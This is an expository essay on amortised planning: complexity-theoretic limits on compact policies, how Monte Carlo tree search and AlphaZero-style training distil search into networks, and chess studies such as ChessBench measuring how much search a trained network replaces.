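The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels. The first level includes NP, the class of problems about whether something exists, such as a route that meets certain conditions. Higher levels alternate "there is" with "for every", as in "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?" Theorists widely believe that no level contains all the problems in the levels above it. If one did, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that extra alternations beyond that level would add no difficulty. The theorem assumes that the hierarchy doesn't collapse,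 which nobody has proved.

The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Jonsson and Backstrom turn this into a planning problem, which can be pictured as a panel with a two-way switch for each of n variables and a light for each possible clause, of which there are at most 8n³. The agent can set each switch only once, to true or false. It can turn on a clause's light if at least one switch named in the clause is set as the clause requires. The goal is to have all the lights on.

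The starting state represents a particular formula by having the lights for its clauses off and all the others on. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula has a solution. The switches, lights and goal are the same for every formula with n variables, so a single universal plan has to handle all of these formulas. It also has to choose correctly from the start, because if x₁ is false in every solution, setting it to true makes the goal permanently unreachable.

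If a small, fast and complete universal plan existed for every n, anyone could test a formula by setting up the panel and following the plan until it signalled success or failure. This would take at most 8n³ + 2n steps, because nothing on the panel ever switches back. A computer could therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly, using one small, fixed function for each n. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that this would collapse the hierarchy to its second level.

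The theorem applies no matter how an engineer obtains the plan. The limit holds even for functions that no program could compute, so unlimited training wouldn't overcome it.

The task is trivial without the limit on size, because the planner can store the first step of a shortest plan for each state in a decision tree that checks one fact at a time. With 20 facts, the agent makes 20 checks, but the tree has about a million leaves. The task is also trivial without the limit on speed, because a planner that outputs only the first step of a shortest plan is small. Ginsberg was therefore right that some policies can't replace planning at a reasonable size, although his count alone couldn't show that this was true of any natural problem.

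A policy can also be small and quick to run if the agent takes more steps. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, studied worlds where the agent can undo every action. There, a tiny universal plan can choose actions at random until the agent reaches the goal. Each choice is quick, and the agent will almost surely succeed if the goal is reachable. But for a world described by 20 yes-or-no facts, the general upper bound on the average number of steps is about 6 × 10¹⁷. In some of these worlds, even the shortest solution takes exponentially many steps. In tests against Graphplan, a conventional planner, neither method was consistently faster.

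### Policies that maximise reward

The same obstacle appears in MDPs. In *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, Liberatore (2002) studied MDPs with compact descriptions, in which a state is a setting of n yes-or-no variables and small circuits give the transition probabilities and rewards. He treated a policy as preprocessing, which is a pure case of amortisation because a solver can spend unlimited time on the MDP in advance, but the agent must choose quickly once it reaches a state.

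We cannot infer a policy's size from how hard it is to find. Liberatore compared this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No general method can solve it, yet each answer is a single bit. He therefore had to show directly that some optimal policies are large.

In his MDP, chance first produces a random 3SAT formula. The agent then either declares the formula unsatisfiable and receives a reward of 1, or lets chance pick a random assignment of true and false to the n variables and receives 2 × 2ⁿ if the assignment satisfies the formula. With three variables, there are eight assignments and the prize is 16. If one assignment works, the gamble is worth 16/8 = 2 on average, which is better than 1. If none works, it is worth 0. An optimal policy must therefore distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. If every compact MDP had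 an optimal policy that fitted in a polynomial-size circuit, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

In practice, a nearly optimal policy would usually be good enough. Allender, Arora and colleagues, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002), showed that for some MDPs even a nearly optimal policy can't be small. Their proof uses a game in which a verifier with little computing power puts randomly chosen questions to a prover with unlimited power. The right answers will always convince the verifier of a true claim, but it will almost certainly reject a false one whatever the prover answers. Such a game exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

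Allender and colleagues turned the game into an MDP. The state is everything in the verifier's memory, the actions are the bits the prover sends, and the agent receives a reward if the verifier accepts. An optimal policy is then a perfect prover. If a small circuit earned just 1% of the optimal reward, the verifier would accept a true claim in at least one game in a hundred. Several hundred games would therefore almost certainly produce an acceptance if the claim were true and none if it were false. The small circuit could thus replace a prover of unlimited power, and polynomial circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE, which theorists consider very unlikely.

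A world with simple rules can require a complicated policy. In these MDPs, each variable's next value depends on only a few others, and the reward depends on a single bit. The researchers remark that the problem can be chosen so that every small policy does very badly on very many inputs. But the states encode the memory of a verifier for a very hard problem, and nobody has shown that driving or stacking shelves involves anything similar.

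### Neural networks

These limits also apply to neural networks, since Boolean circuits can compute all the standard kinds of function that engineers fit to data. Ginsberg's count applies too. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits of storage, so it can't store independent yes-or-no answers for more than 16 billion situations. It could store one for every combination of readings from 33 binary sensors, but not from 34. A network that acts well across many more situations than that must exploit some regularity among them.

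Depth imposes a separate limit. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) compares the difficulty of representing an environment's rules with that of representing its optimal action values. In its simplest example, a state is a row of n bits, an action flips two different bits, and the agent receives a reward when all the bits are 0. Each action changes the number of 1s by two or not at all, so the agent can reach the reward only if it starts with an even number of 1s.

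A small circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the rules, but the optimal values depend on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers need exponential size to compute this. Zhu and colleagues extended the result to a broader class of MDPs. In their experiments on simulated robots, trained networks consistently approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than the optimal action values.

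The theoretical result has limited implications for learned policies because an agent can act optimally in the example without representing the values. The values are hard for these circuits to compute, but the optimal policy is easy: turn off any two 1s, and repeat. If the number of 1s is odd, no action leads to a reward, so every choice is equally good.

The result also depends on the kind of gate. A neuron can add up its inputs and output 1 when the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A network with n inputs can use n such neurons, with thresholds from 1 to n. The output layer adds the first neuron's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's and so on. The total is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd and 0 when it is even, so two layers are enough for any n.

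This matters for transformers, the networks behind most language models, which run a fixed number of layers in each forward pass. A problem can require fewer layers than the number of steps in one method of solving it, so a transformer with 50 layers may be able to compute the result of a 1,000-step calculation. For example, someone who checks 1,000 bits one at a time, switching between "odd" and "even", takes 1,000 steps, but the network above needs only two layers.

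Some limits remain whatever the architecture. Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem applies to any family of transformers whose size grows polynomially, because one pass through such a network takes only polynomial time. A language model can compute for longer by reading back its own text. But if the length of that text is also polynomial, so is the total computation, and the model still can't handle every 3SAT panel unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

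### Structured tasks and typical cases

All these theorems describe how the required size grows as problems get larger, so they give no figure for a problem of fixed size, such as chess on its 8 × 8 board. Only experiments can show how well a network of a given size plays chess without search. The theorems also concern the worst case. A policy that failed on one 3SAT panel in a billion would be incomplete but might still be adequate.

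In the blocks world, the other cases can be much easier. Gupta and Nau attribute the difficulty of finding shortest plans there to a kind of conflict between goals that they call a deadlock. Without deadlocks, a simple method that improves the situation one move at a time finds a shortest plan in time proportional to n³. Whether a compact policy can act optimally therefore depends on how often deadlocks occur in the problems it is given, which we can't learn from a worst-case theorem.

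Jonsson and Backstrom also identified a class of problems that do have small, fast universal plans, namely those where a planner can find a shortest plan in polynomial time. For these problems, a policy that runs the planner and outputs only the first step is both small and fast, and it is compact because it plans. Blockhead's central circuit has no model of its world and is compact because it follows general rules instead. If a small network succeeds in far more situations than it could memorise, we can rule out that it only retrieves stored answers, but we can't tell from its size whether it has learned heuristics or a planning procedure.

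## How is search trained into a network?

Networks can be trained on anything from the recorded decisions of a search program to rewards alone. The search program is usually Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. A network's training history shows what it learned from, but its size doesn't show whether it plans.

### Monte Carlo tree search

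MCTS builds its tree by running many simulated games from the current position. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, divide each simulation into two phases. In the tree phase, the program moves down the existing tree. At each state s, it takes the action a with the highest score:

r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) )

Here n(s) is the number of earlier simulations that passed through s, n(s, a) is the number that took action a there, and r(s, a) is the total reward from those that took action a. The first term is the average reward from the action so far. The second term is largest for actions the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight.

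When the program reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position and starts a rollout, typically playing random moves until the game ends. It then goes back along the path it took through the tree, adding 1 to each count and the game's result to each total. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search of this kind finds strong actions for one position but produces nothing that carries over to others. A network can generalise across positions.

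### Copying a planner

The most direct way to store search in a network is to run a planner, record its choices and train the network to reproduce them. Guo, Singh and colleagues did this for seven Atari games in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014). For most of the games, their planner used MCTS to simulate 10,000 futures, up to 300 steps deep, before each action. It took seconds per action and needed the exact contents of the console's memory. The network received only the last four screen images and chose an action in a ten-thousandth of a second. To produce its training data, the researchers had the planner play each game 800 times, which took a few days per game.

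They compared the copy with DQN, a model-free network with the same architecture. The copy scored higher in every game except Pong, which both played almost perfectly. Its share of the planner's advantage over DQN varied widely between games. In Q*bert, DQN scored 1,952, the copy 11,574 and the planner 18,850. In Space Invaders, the scores were 581, 672 and 2,354, so the copy gained only about 5% of the planner's advantage.

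The network also copied the planner's limits. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and can earn a large reward by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the planner looked ahead, so the planner did not deliberately collect divers, and neither did the network. The network's behaviour came from the short horizon of the planner that trained it, but an observer might conclude that the network itself plans only a short way ahead.

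Copying is also limited because the planner's games contain only situations the planner reaches, and a network that makes different mistakes will reach others. Guo and colleagues therefore let the partly trained network play and used the planner to choose an action in each situation the network reached. This raised the average score from 2,273 to 2,701 in Seaquest and from 175 to 215 in Breakout, but made little difference in three other games. ChessBench, a large collection of positions scored by the chess engine Stockfish, later made this kind of copying possible for chess.

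### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

A network that only copies a fixed planner is unlikely to become much better than the planner. Expert iteration, introduced by Anthony and colleagues, improves the planner as well. The network plays against itself to produce positions, MCTS analyses them, and the network trains on the results. MCTS then uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine, and the cycle repeats.

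The method was tested on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The network was initially trained to copy an MCTS program that ran 10,000 simulations per move, and then won 87 of 162 games against it. MCTS guided by the network won 97% of its games against MCTS alone. The network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the number of simulations without a network produced a win rate of only 56%. Later networks comfortably beat earlier versions of the full search.

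DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, which used about 100,000 times as much computation in training, and then for AlphaZero. According to *Policy Gradient Search*, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. It replaces random rollouts with the network's estimate of a position's value, and the network's policy π enters the selection score directly:

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N / (1 + n(s, a))

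Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found for action a in s, and N is the number of times it has chosen any action in s. The network makes the search far more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searches 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Suppose a position has three moves, X, Y and Z, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After 99 simulations, the search has tried them 60, 29 and 10 times and found average values of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.55. With c = 1, their scores are:

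X: 0.60 + 0.5 × 9.95 / 61 = 0.682

Y: 0.56 + 0.4 × 9.95 / 30 = 0.693

Z: 0.55 + 0.1 × 9.95 / 11 = 0.640

The hundredth simulation therefore tries Y, even though X has the better average. The final visit counts are 60, 30 and 10, so the network's training target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output:

−(0.6 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.921 nats

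A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The lowest possible loss is 0.898, which the network would reach if it matched the target exactly. This minimum is above zero because the target spreads probability over several moves.

The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the network's probability minus the target, so here the slopes are −0.1, 0.1 and 0. A step of size 1 down these slopes raises the score for X by 0.1 and lowers the score for Y by 0.1. The probabilities become 0.545, 0.357 and 0.099, and the loss falls to 0.905. Real training changes the network's weights instead of the scores. The network uses the same weights for every position, so an update for one position also changes the policy in others.

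### What the visit counts leave out

The hundred simulations explored many continuations, but the target contains only three numbers. It is the same whether X received its 60 visits because it wins a rook four moves later or because it leads to a safe endgame. The loss depends only on how close the network's probabilities are to the target, so reproducing the winning line gives no advantage over reaching the same numbers another way. In the Hex experiments, the result of 10,000 simulations fitted into well under a kilobyte. Training a language model on another model's written reasoning is different because the text includes intermediate steps.

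Visit counts contain more information than the best move alone. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move that MCTS chose and another on the proportions of visits. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the network trained on proportions was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, where a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. When two moves are nearly equal, their visit counts tend to be similar, so the loss for preferring the wrong one is small. This can leave more of the network's capacity for positions where the choice matters. But a more detailed target isn't always better. Guo and colleagues also trained networks to predict the planner's value for every action, and these scored lower than the networks trained on its choices in four of the seven games.

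A network trained only on a planner's answers, without the steps that led to them, might still learn to work out the answers step by step, as in the L/R problem with varying payments.

### Is the policy a cache of search results?

It is tempting to think of AlphaZero's policy as a cache in which training deposits the answers that search has found. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give a mathematical reason to doubt this picture. They proved that the proportions of visits in AlphaZero's search approximate the solution of an optimisation problem:

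π̄ = arg max over y of [ Σₐ q(a) y(a) − λ KL(π, y) ]

Here y is a candidate policy for the current position and q(a) is the value the search has found for action a, so the sum is the expected value of following y. KL(π, y) measures how far y departs from the network's existing policy π, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the network's policy.

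In the example with three moves, the exact solution is about 0.603, 0.322 and 0.074, close to the visit proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Y had 29 of the first 99 visits, less than its share in the solution, and the selection formula chose Y next. Grill and colleagues proved that the formula never chooses an action that already has more than its share, if each action's count starts with one extra visit.

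Some model-free algorithms solve the same kind of problem without a search tree. They estimate action values from experience, then move the policy towards higher values while keeping it close to the old one. On this reading, AlphaZero approximates the same procedure but estimates the values with tree search.

Suppose the network learned the exact solution perfectly, then searched the same position again and found the same values. The probability of X would rise from 60% to about 69%, because the second search would start from the improved policy, whereas a cache would store the same answer again. With enough repetitions, the network would play X almost every time. The trained policy is therefore the product of many successive improvements, and it may be one that no single search ever produced.

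Visit counts can also be a poor record of what a search found. With 18 actions and five simulations, at least 13 actions receive no visits. If the last simulation reveals an excellent move, that move's count rises by only one. Grill and colleagues compared visit counts with the exact solution on the video game Ms Pacman, using a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model. With five simulations per step, the exact solution improved performance greatly, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference. The finished policy is still like a cache in that it can supply an action without further search.

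### Learning without a search program

In Dyna, the family of methods that includes Dyna-Q, the agent learns from real steps and from steps it simulates with a model, and has no search tree to copy. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Richard Sutton described learning as a way of "compiling planning results", with no planning between perception and action. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1991), he also related one version of Dyna to universal plans.

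Model-free learning also removes the simulated steps. In Q-learning, the method on which Dyna-Q builds, the agent changes its estimate after each real step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α is the size of the adjustment. Take the original L/R problem, with all estimates starting at 0, α at one half and no discounting. If the agent chooses R and then up in each of three attempts, its estimate for up rises from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Its estimate for R rises to 0.5, 2.25 and 3.875, because each update at S uses the latest estimate at B. After three attempts, the estimate for R already exceeds the 3 that L yields. With more practice, the estimates approach 6 for up and 7 for R, the values that backward induction finds.

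One reason to count this as amortised planning, even though no planner ever ran, is that Dyna-Q applies exactly the same update to real and simulated steps. Sutton (1990) describes Dyna as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. If an update counts as planning when the reward and next state come from a model, it seems arbitrary not to call the same update planning when they come from the world. Real and simulated steps can also produce the same table of values. Grill and colleagues' result strengthens the case by putting training with tree search and some model-free methods into the same mathematical family.

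The main argument against this view is that planning involves working out what would happen under actions the agent hasn't taken, while a Q-learning agent only adjusts an estimate in response to what did happen. The agent in the example never derived and compared the consequences of L and R, so training had no completed planning to store. Anthony and colleagues draw a related distinction. In expert iteration, search discovers the plans and the network generalises them, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the network has to do both.

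A model also lets an agent revise its estimate for an action without taking that action again. If the 6 at B drops to 1, as in the earlier case, and each agent discovers the drop by starting directly at B, Dyna can update its model, simulate the move from S to B and lower its estimate for R before it returns to S, whereas the Q-learning agent keeps its old estimate until it next takes R.

This difference is a good reason to use "amortised planning" only for training in which a model or search program worked out the consequences of actions. Model-free training is better called amortised optimisation, which needs only a score for the network's choices.

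### Training past the search

A network can also learn from search first and from its own games afterwards. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero. The network had learned to reproduce MCTS visit counts, but the researchers wanted it to play well without search, choosing each move in one forward pass.

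They argue that visit counts are a noisy target for this purpose. The counts record how a search divided its effort, which is only an indirect guide to the move most likely to win for a player without search. In the earlier example, Z received 10 visits partly because the formula favours moves the search has seldom tried. The training positions are also a poor match, because they come from games played with search, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions. Guo and colleagues had met the same problem in Atari games.

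Miłosz and colleagues therefore had the network play itself without search and trained it on the consequences. The network estimates the expected score v of the player to move, so the estimated gain from a move that leads from s to s′ is:

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

The term 1 − v(s′) converts the opponent's expected score into the mover's. If the network gives the mover 0.60 before the move and the opponent 0.30 after it, the gain is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and training makes the move more likely. To stop the policy from concentrating on too few moves, the researchers added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Without any such restraint, self-play put 99.9% of the probability on one sequence of opening moves.

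After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four from 77% to 81%. Playing strength improved less, with the best version gaining 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points and scoring 361 wins, 318 draws and 321 losses against the original. The researchers warn that the Elo gain is probably inflated because it comes from the best of many configurations, and that they trained each configuration only once.

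The source of the training positions matters, as a comparison with a network trained directly on puzzle solutions shows. That network solved 96.8% of the puzzles, but its rating fell by 258 Elo points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. It had learned from a fixed collection of positions instead of positions from its own games.

The successful training mostly reordered moves that the original network already rated highly. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the correct move was its second choice. The training corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the correct move a probability below 5%. In one puzzle, the original network's value estimate correctly showed a certain win after a queen sacrifice, but its policy ranked the sacrifice only third. Training on the network's own games brought the policy into line with the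 value estimate.

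## How much search does a trained policy replace?

One way to measure how much search a policy replaces is to find out how much a weaker program has to search before it plays equally well. Another is to add search to the policy and see how much stronger it becomes. Researchers usually do this with board games, where Elo ratings put players with and without search on one scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game is:

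1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

### Strength with and without search

The best-known comparison comes from Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move without search. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

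Yet a single run of the new network, rated 3,055, played nearly as well as the full search of AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015, also searched for five seconds per move, on 176 graphics processors. But its search relied on weaker networks, and a search plays much better with a stronger network. In a separate test with five seconds of search, two changes to the network's architecture each added about 600 points. The number of simulations a policy can replace therefore depends on which network guides them.

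The length of the search matters too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program built with limited computing power. Its network alone was rated 1,658, and searching with 100,000 simulations per move added 1,593 points, for a rating of 3,251. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations contributed only 137 of those points. A much smaller network distilled from the first reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, about 240 points below the original with 10,000, so ten times as much search did not make up for the smaller network's lower accuracy.

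Better networks haven't made search redundant. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network with 191 million parameters, distilled from Leela Chess Zero to play without search. Adding the network to the full Leela program, which uses search, also made that program stronger, and versions of it finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

### Exchanging search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it takes to do without search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, saved copies during training, and tested a selection of them on a 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Training with ten times as much computation cut the computation needed per move by a factor of about fifteen, for the same playing strength. This held down to a tree of one node, where there is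 no search.

At that rate, an agent with 100 times as much training needs 1/225 of the computation per move. Whether the extra training reduces total computation depends on how many moves the agent will make. Suppose training uses T units of computation and each move uses c. Ten times as much training uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of c on every move, so the savings match the extra training after about 9.6 × T/c moves. If the original training uses as much computation as a million moves, the agent has to make about 9.6 million moves to reach that point.

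Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, because a search only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play across all positions. The two substitute for each other easily, which suggests that Hex positions have a lot in common. But this result comes from one game on a small board, where the best agents already played perfectly. The training needed for perfect play also rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

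Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, asked at which stage search helps most. MuZero uses search to compute the targets its network learns from, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. The researchers built versions that used search for only some of these purposes and tested them on eight tasks: three arcade-style games, three tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body, 9 × 9 Go, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They scored performance on a scale where an untrained network was 0% and full MuZero was 100%.

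A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its targets, and never searched to choose actions, reached a median of 46.7%. Using full search only to compute targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning is most useful during learning. They also found that looking two steps ahead was often enough, even in Go.

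This is consistent with the 2,130 points that AlphaGo Zero gained from searching during play. A median over eight tasks can be small even when the effect in one of them is large, and a strong Go opponent exploits small errors that might matter little in an arcade game.

### ChessBench

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search. They built the ChessBench dataset from 10 million games between people on the website Lichess. The games contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 searched every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

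Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score c into a percentage chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A one-pawn advantage corresponds to a 59% chance of winning, and every forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. The researchers divided this scale into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right one.

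The study compared three training targets. In action-value prediction, the network receives a position and a move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program evaluates every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest estimate. In state-value prediction, the network receives only a position, so the program uses the rules to generate the position after each legal move, and plays the move whose resulting position the network rates worst for the opponent. In behavioural cloning, the network receives a position and predicts Stockfish's preferred move.

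Training on action values gave the best results in tests with a small network, largely because each game yields about thirty times as many action values as state values or best-move labels. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks were about equally strong, and both were roughly 250 Elo points stronger than the behavioural cloning network. The paper's main explanation for this gap is that a label naming only the best move contains less information.

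Their main networks used action values and had up to 270 million parameters. These are the results that Ruoss and colleagues report for the largest one and for several engines:

| Player | Computation for each move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | scores each legal move once | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | one network run | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | scores each next position once | 1992 | 82.0% |
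| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | one network run | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | scores each next position once | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, normal search | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer solved almost as many of the 10,000 puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

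Memorisation can explain very little of the 95.4% score on the puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The overlap was larger for ordinary test positions, at 14.7%, but the overlapping positions were mostly from the first few moves of the game.

The transformer was still 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had trained it, so it would be expected to score about 9% against it. Giving Stockfish up to ten times longer to produce the labels did not consistently improve a smaller network. Deeper networks generally did better up to about 16 layers, but 32 layers gave no further improvement. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that they had not achieved perfect distillation, and they did not know whether larger networks would.

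### How strong, and how searchless?

On Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against humans only. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Its rating against mostly other programs was 2299. They suggested that the ratings differ because humans resign lost games while programs play on, because programs are better at punishing tactical mistakes, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

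*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned the claim because few people on Lichess challenge programs and those who do may be unusual. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against humans, and the poster withdrew the objection. The reply settles the question only for blitz, because a human given more time can think further ahead, while a network with a fixed amount of computation plays no better.

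Claims about newer networks have similar weaknesses. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a Leela network, won 5–0 without search against a human rated above 2100. A player rated 2300 could be expected to beat a 2100 player 5–0 up to about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the other evidence for grandmaster-level labels comes from online blitz and from ratings among engines.

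Goldberg (2024) objected to the word "searchless" because training involved a great deal of search. By his estimate, Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, so each label summarises a large search by a superhuman player. Ruoss and colleagues say this openly, and it is what one would expect of amortisation, but it means the network didn't learn chess by imitating human moves.

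Goldberg's other objection is that the program used search during play. Because every forced win counts as 100%, a network in a winning position may keep switching between winning moves without giving checkmate. To prevent this, the program consulted Stockfish, which searches, whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also scored all five above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. This helped the network finish games it was already winning, so it may have raised the ratings somewhat, but it can't explain how the network reached those positions.

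The state-value version still searches one move deep, because it compares every position that a legal move can lead to. The action-value version doesn't generate those positions, but it still runs the network once for each legal move, using a list of moves supplied by the program. Only the behavioural cloning version chooses a move with a single run of the network.

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) estimates that checking every next position with a value network is typically about 150 Elo points stronger than playing the policy network's first choice. In the results above, the difference was 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. This shallow search can still be slow. When Ruoss and colleagues scored the next positions one at a time, Leela took 117 milliseconds per move, about as long as its search with 400 simulations.

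"Searchless" therefore describes the network fairly, but the program around it only loosely. The objections don't overturn the main result, because a search one move deep is tiny compared with the search that produced the labels.

### Unfamiliar positions and rules

A policy that has learned something equivalent to search should be able to handle unfamiliar positions when the rules are the same. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed from the behavioural-cloning part of ChessBench about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those where White has three queens. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network on the remaining positions and allowed it to choose illegal moves.

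In positions of the removed kinds, the network chose a legal move at least 97% of the time. It found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles of these kinds, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. In positions the researchers made up, with as many as fifteen white knights and four white rooks, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal.

The network chose good moves less reliably than legal ones. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, but in only about 30% of those with extra pieces or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. In the positions full of knights and rooks, it agreed 2% of the time. Agreement is an imperfect measure of move quality because several moves may be equally good. This may be why the network did better on puzzles, where usually only one move works.

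Whole games against Stockfish give a clearer comparison with search. The network played Stockfish at levels 0 to 4 out of 20, which Mészáros and colleagues had weakened by adding noise to the search. It finished between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess, and between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces on the back rows. The loss of familiar openings can't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Ruoss and colleagues found a similar drop with their network of 9 million parameters, whose rating against programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

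Against opponents on Lichess, the network of Mészáros and colleagues seemed to play about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess, with ratings of 1571 and 1550. They suggest that people, like the network, rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The amount of search a policy appears to replace therefore depends on the opponent as well as the positions.

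The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It finished last, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Its poor results as Black are weak evidence about planning, because its only input was the board, which didn't indicate that the goal had changed. A planner still trying to give checkmate would have had the same problem.

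Chess960 has the same goal as ordinary chess and, apart from castling, the same piece moves. A program that knows the rules can search in the same way in both games, so the network's decline suggests that much of its strength came from knowledge about ordinary positions. The network might still plan internally but misjudge the unfamiliar positions it reaches. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's search, which depends on learned estimates, could compensate for small changes in the environment but didn't produce strong generalisation by itself.

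The tests are strong evidence against stored answers as the only explanation. The training data contained no positions with three white queens, and a network that copied the move from the most similar position it had seen would probably make illegal moves much more often than this one did. General rules about how pieces move and which captures are good would explain the results, and so would a limited form of look-ahead.

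### Equal strength and different methods

Players with similar ratings can differ in how well they solve puzzles. In the ChessBench tournament, the transformer and Leela's policy network were rated 2299 and 2292, but the transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Leela's network only 88.6%. Leela's network must have played better than the transformer in other kinds of position. AlphaZero with search solved about as many puzzles as the transformer, but its rating was 171 points higher.

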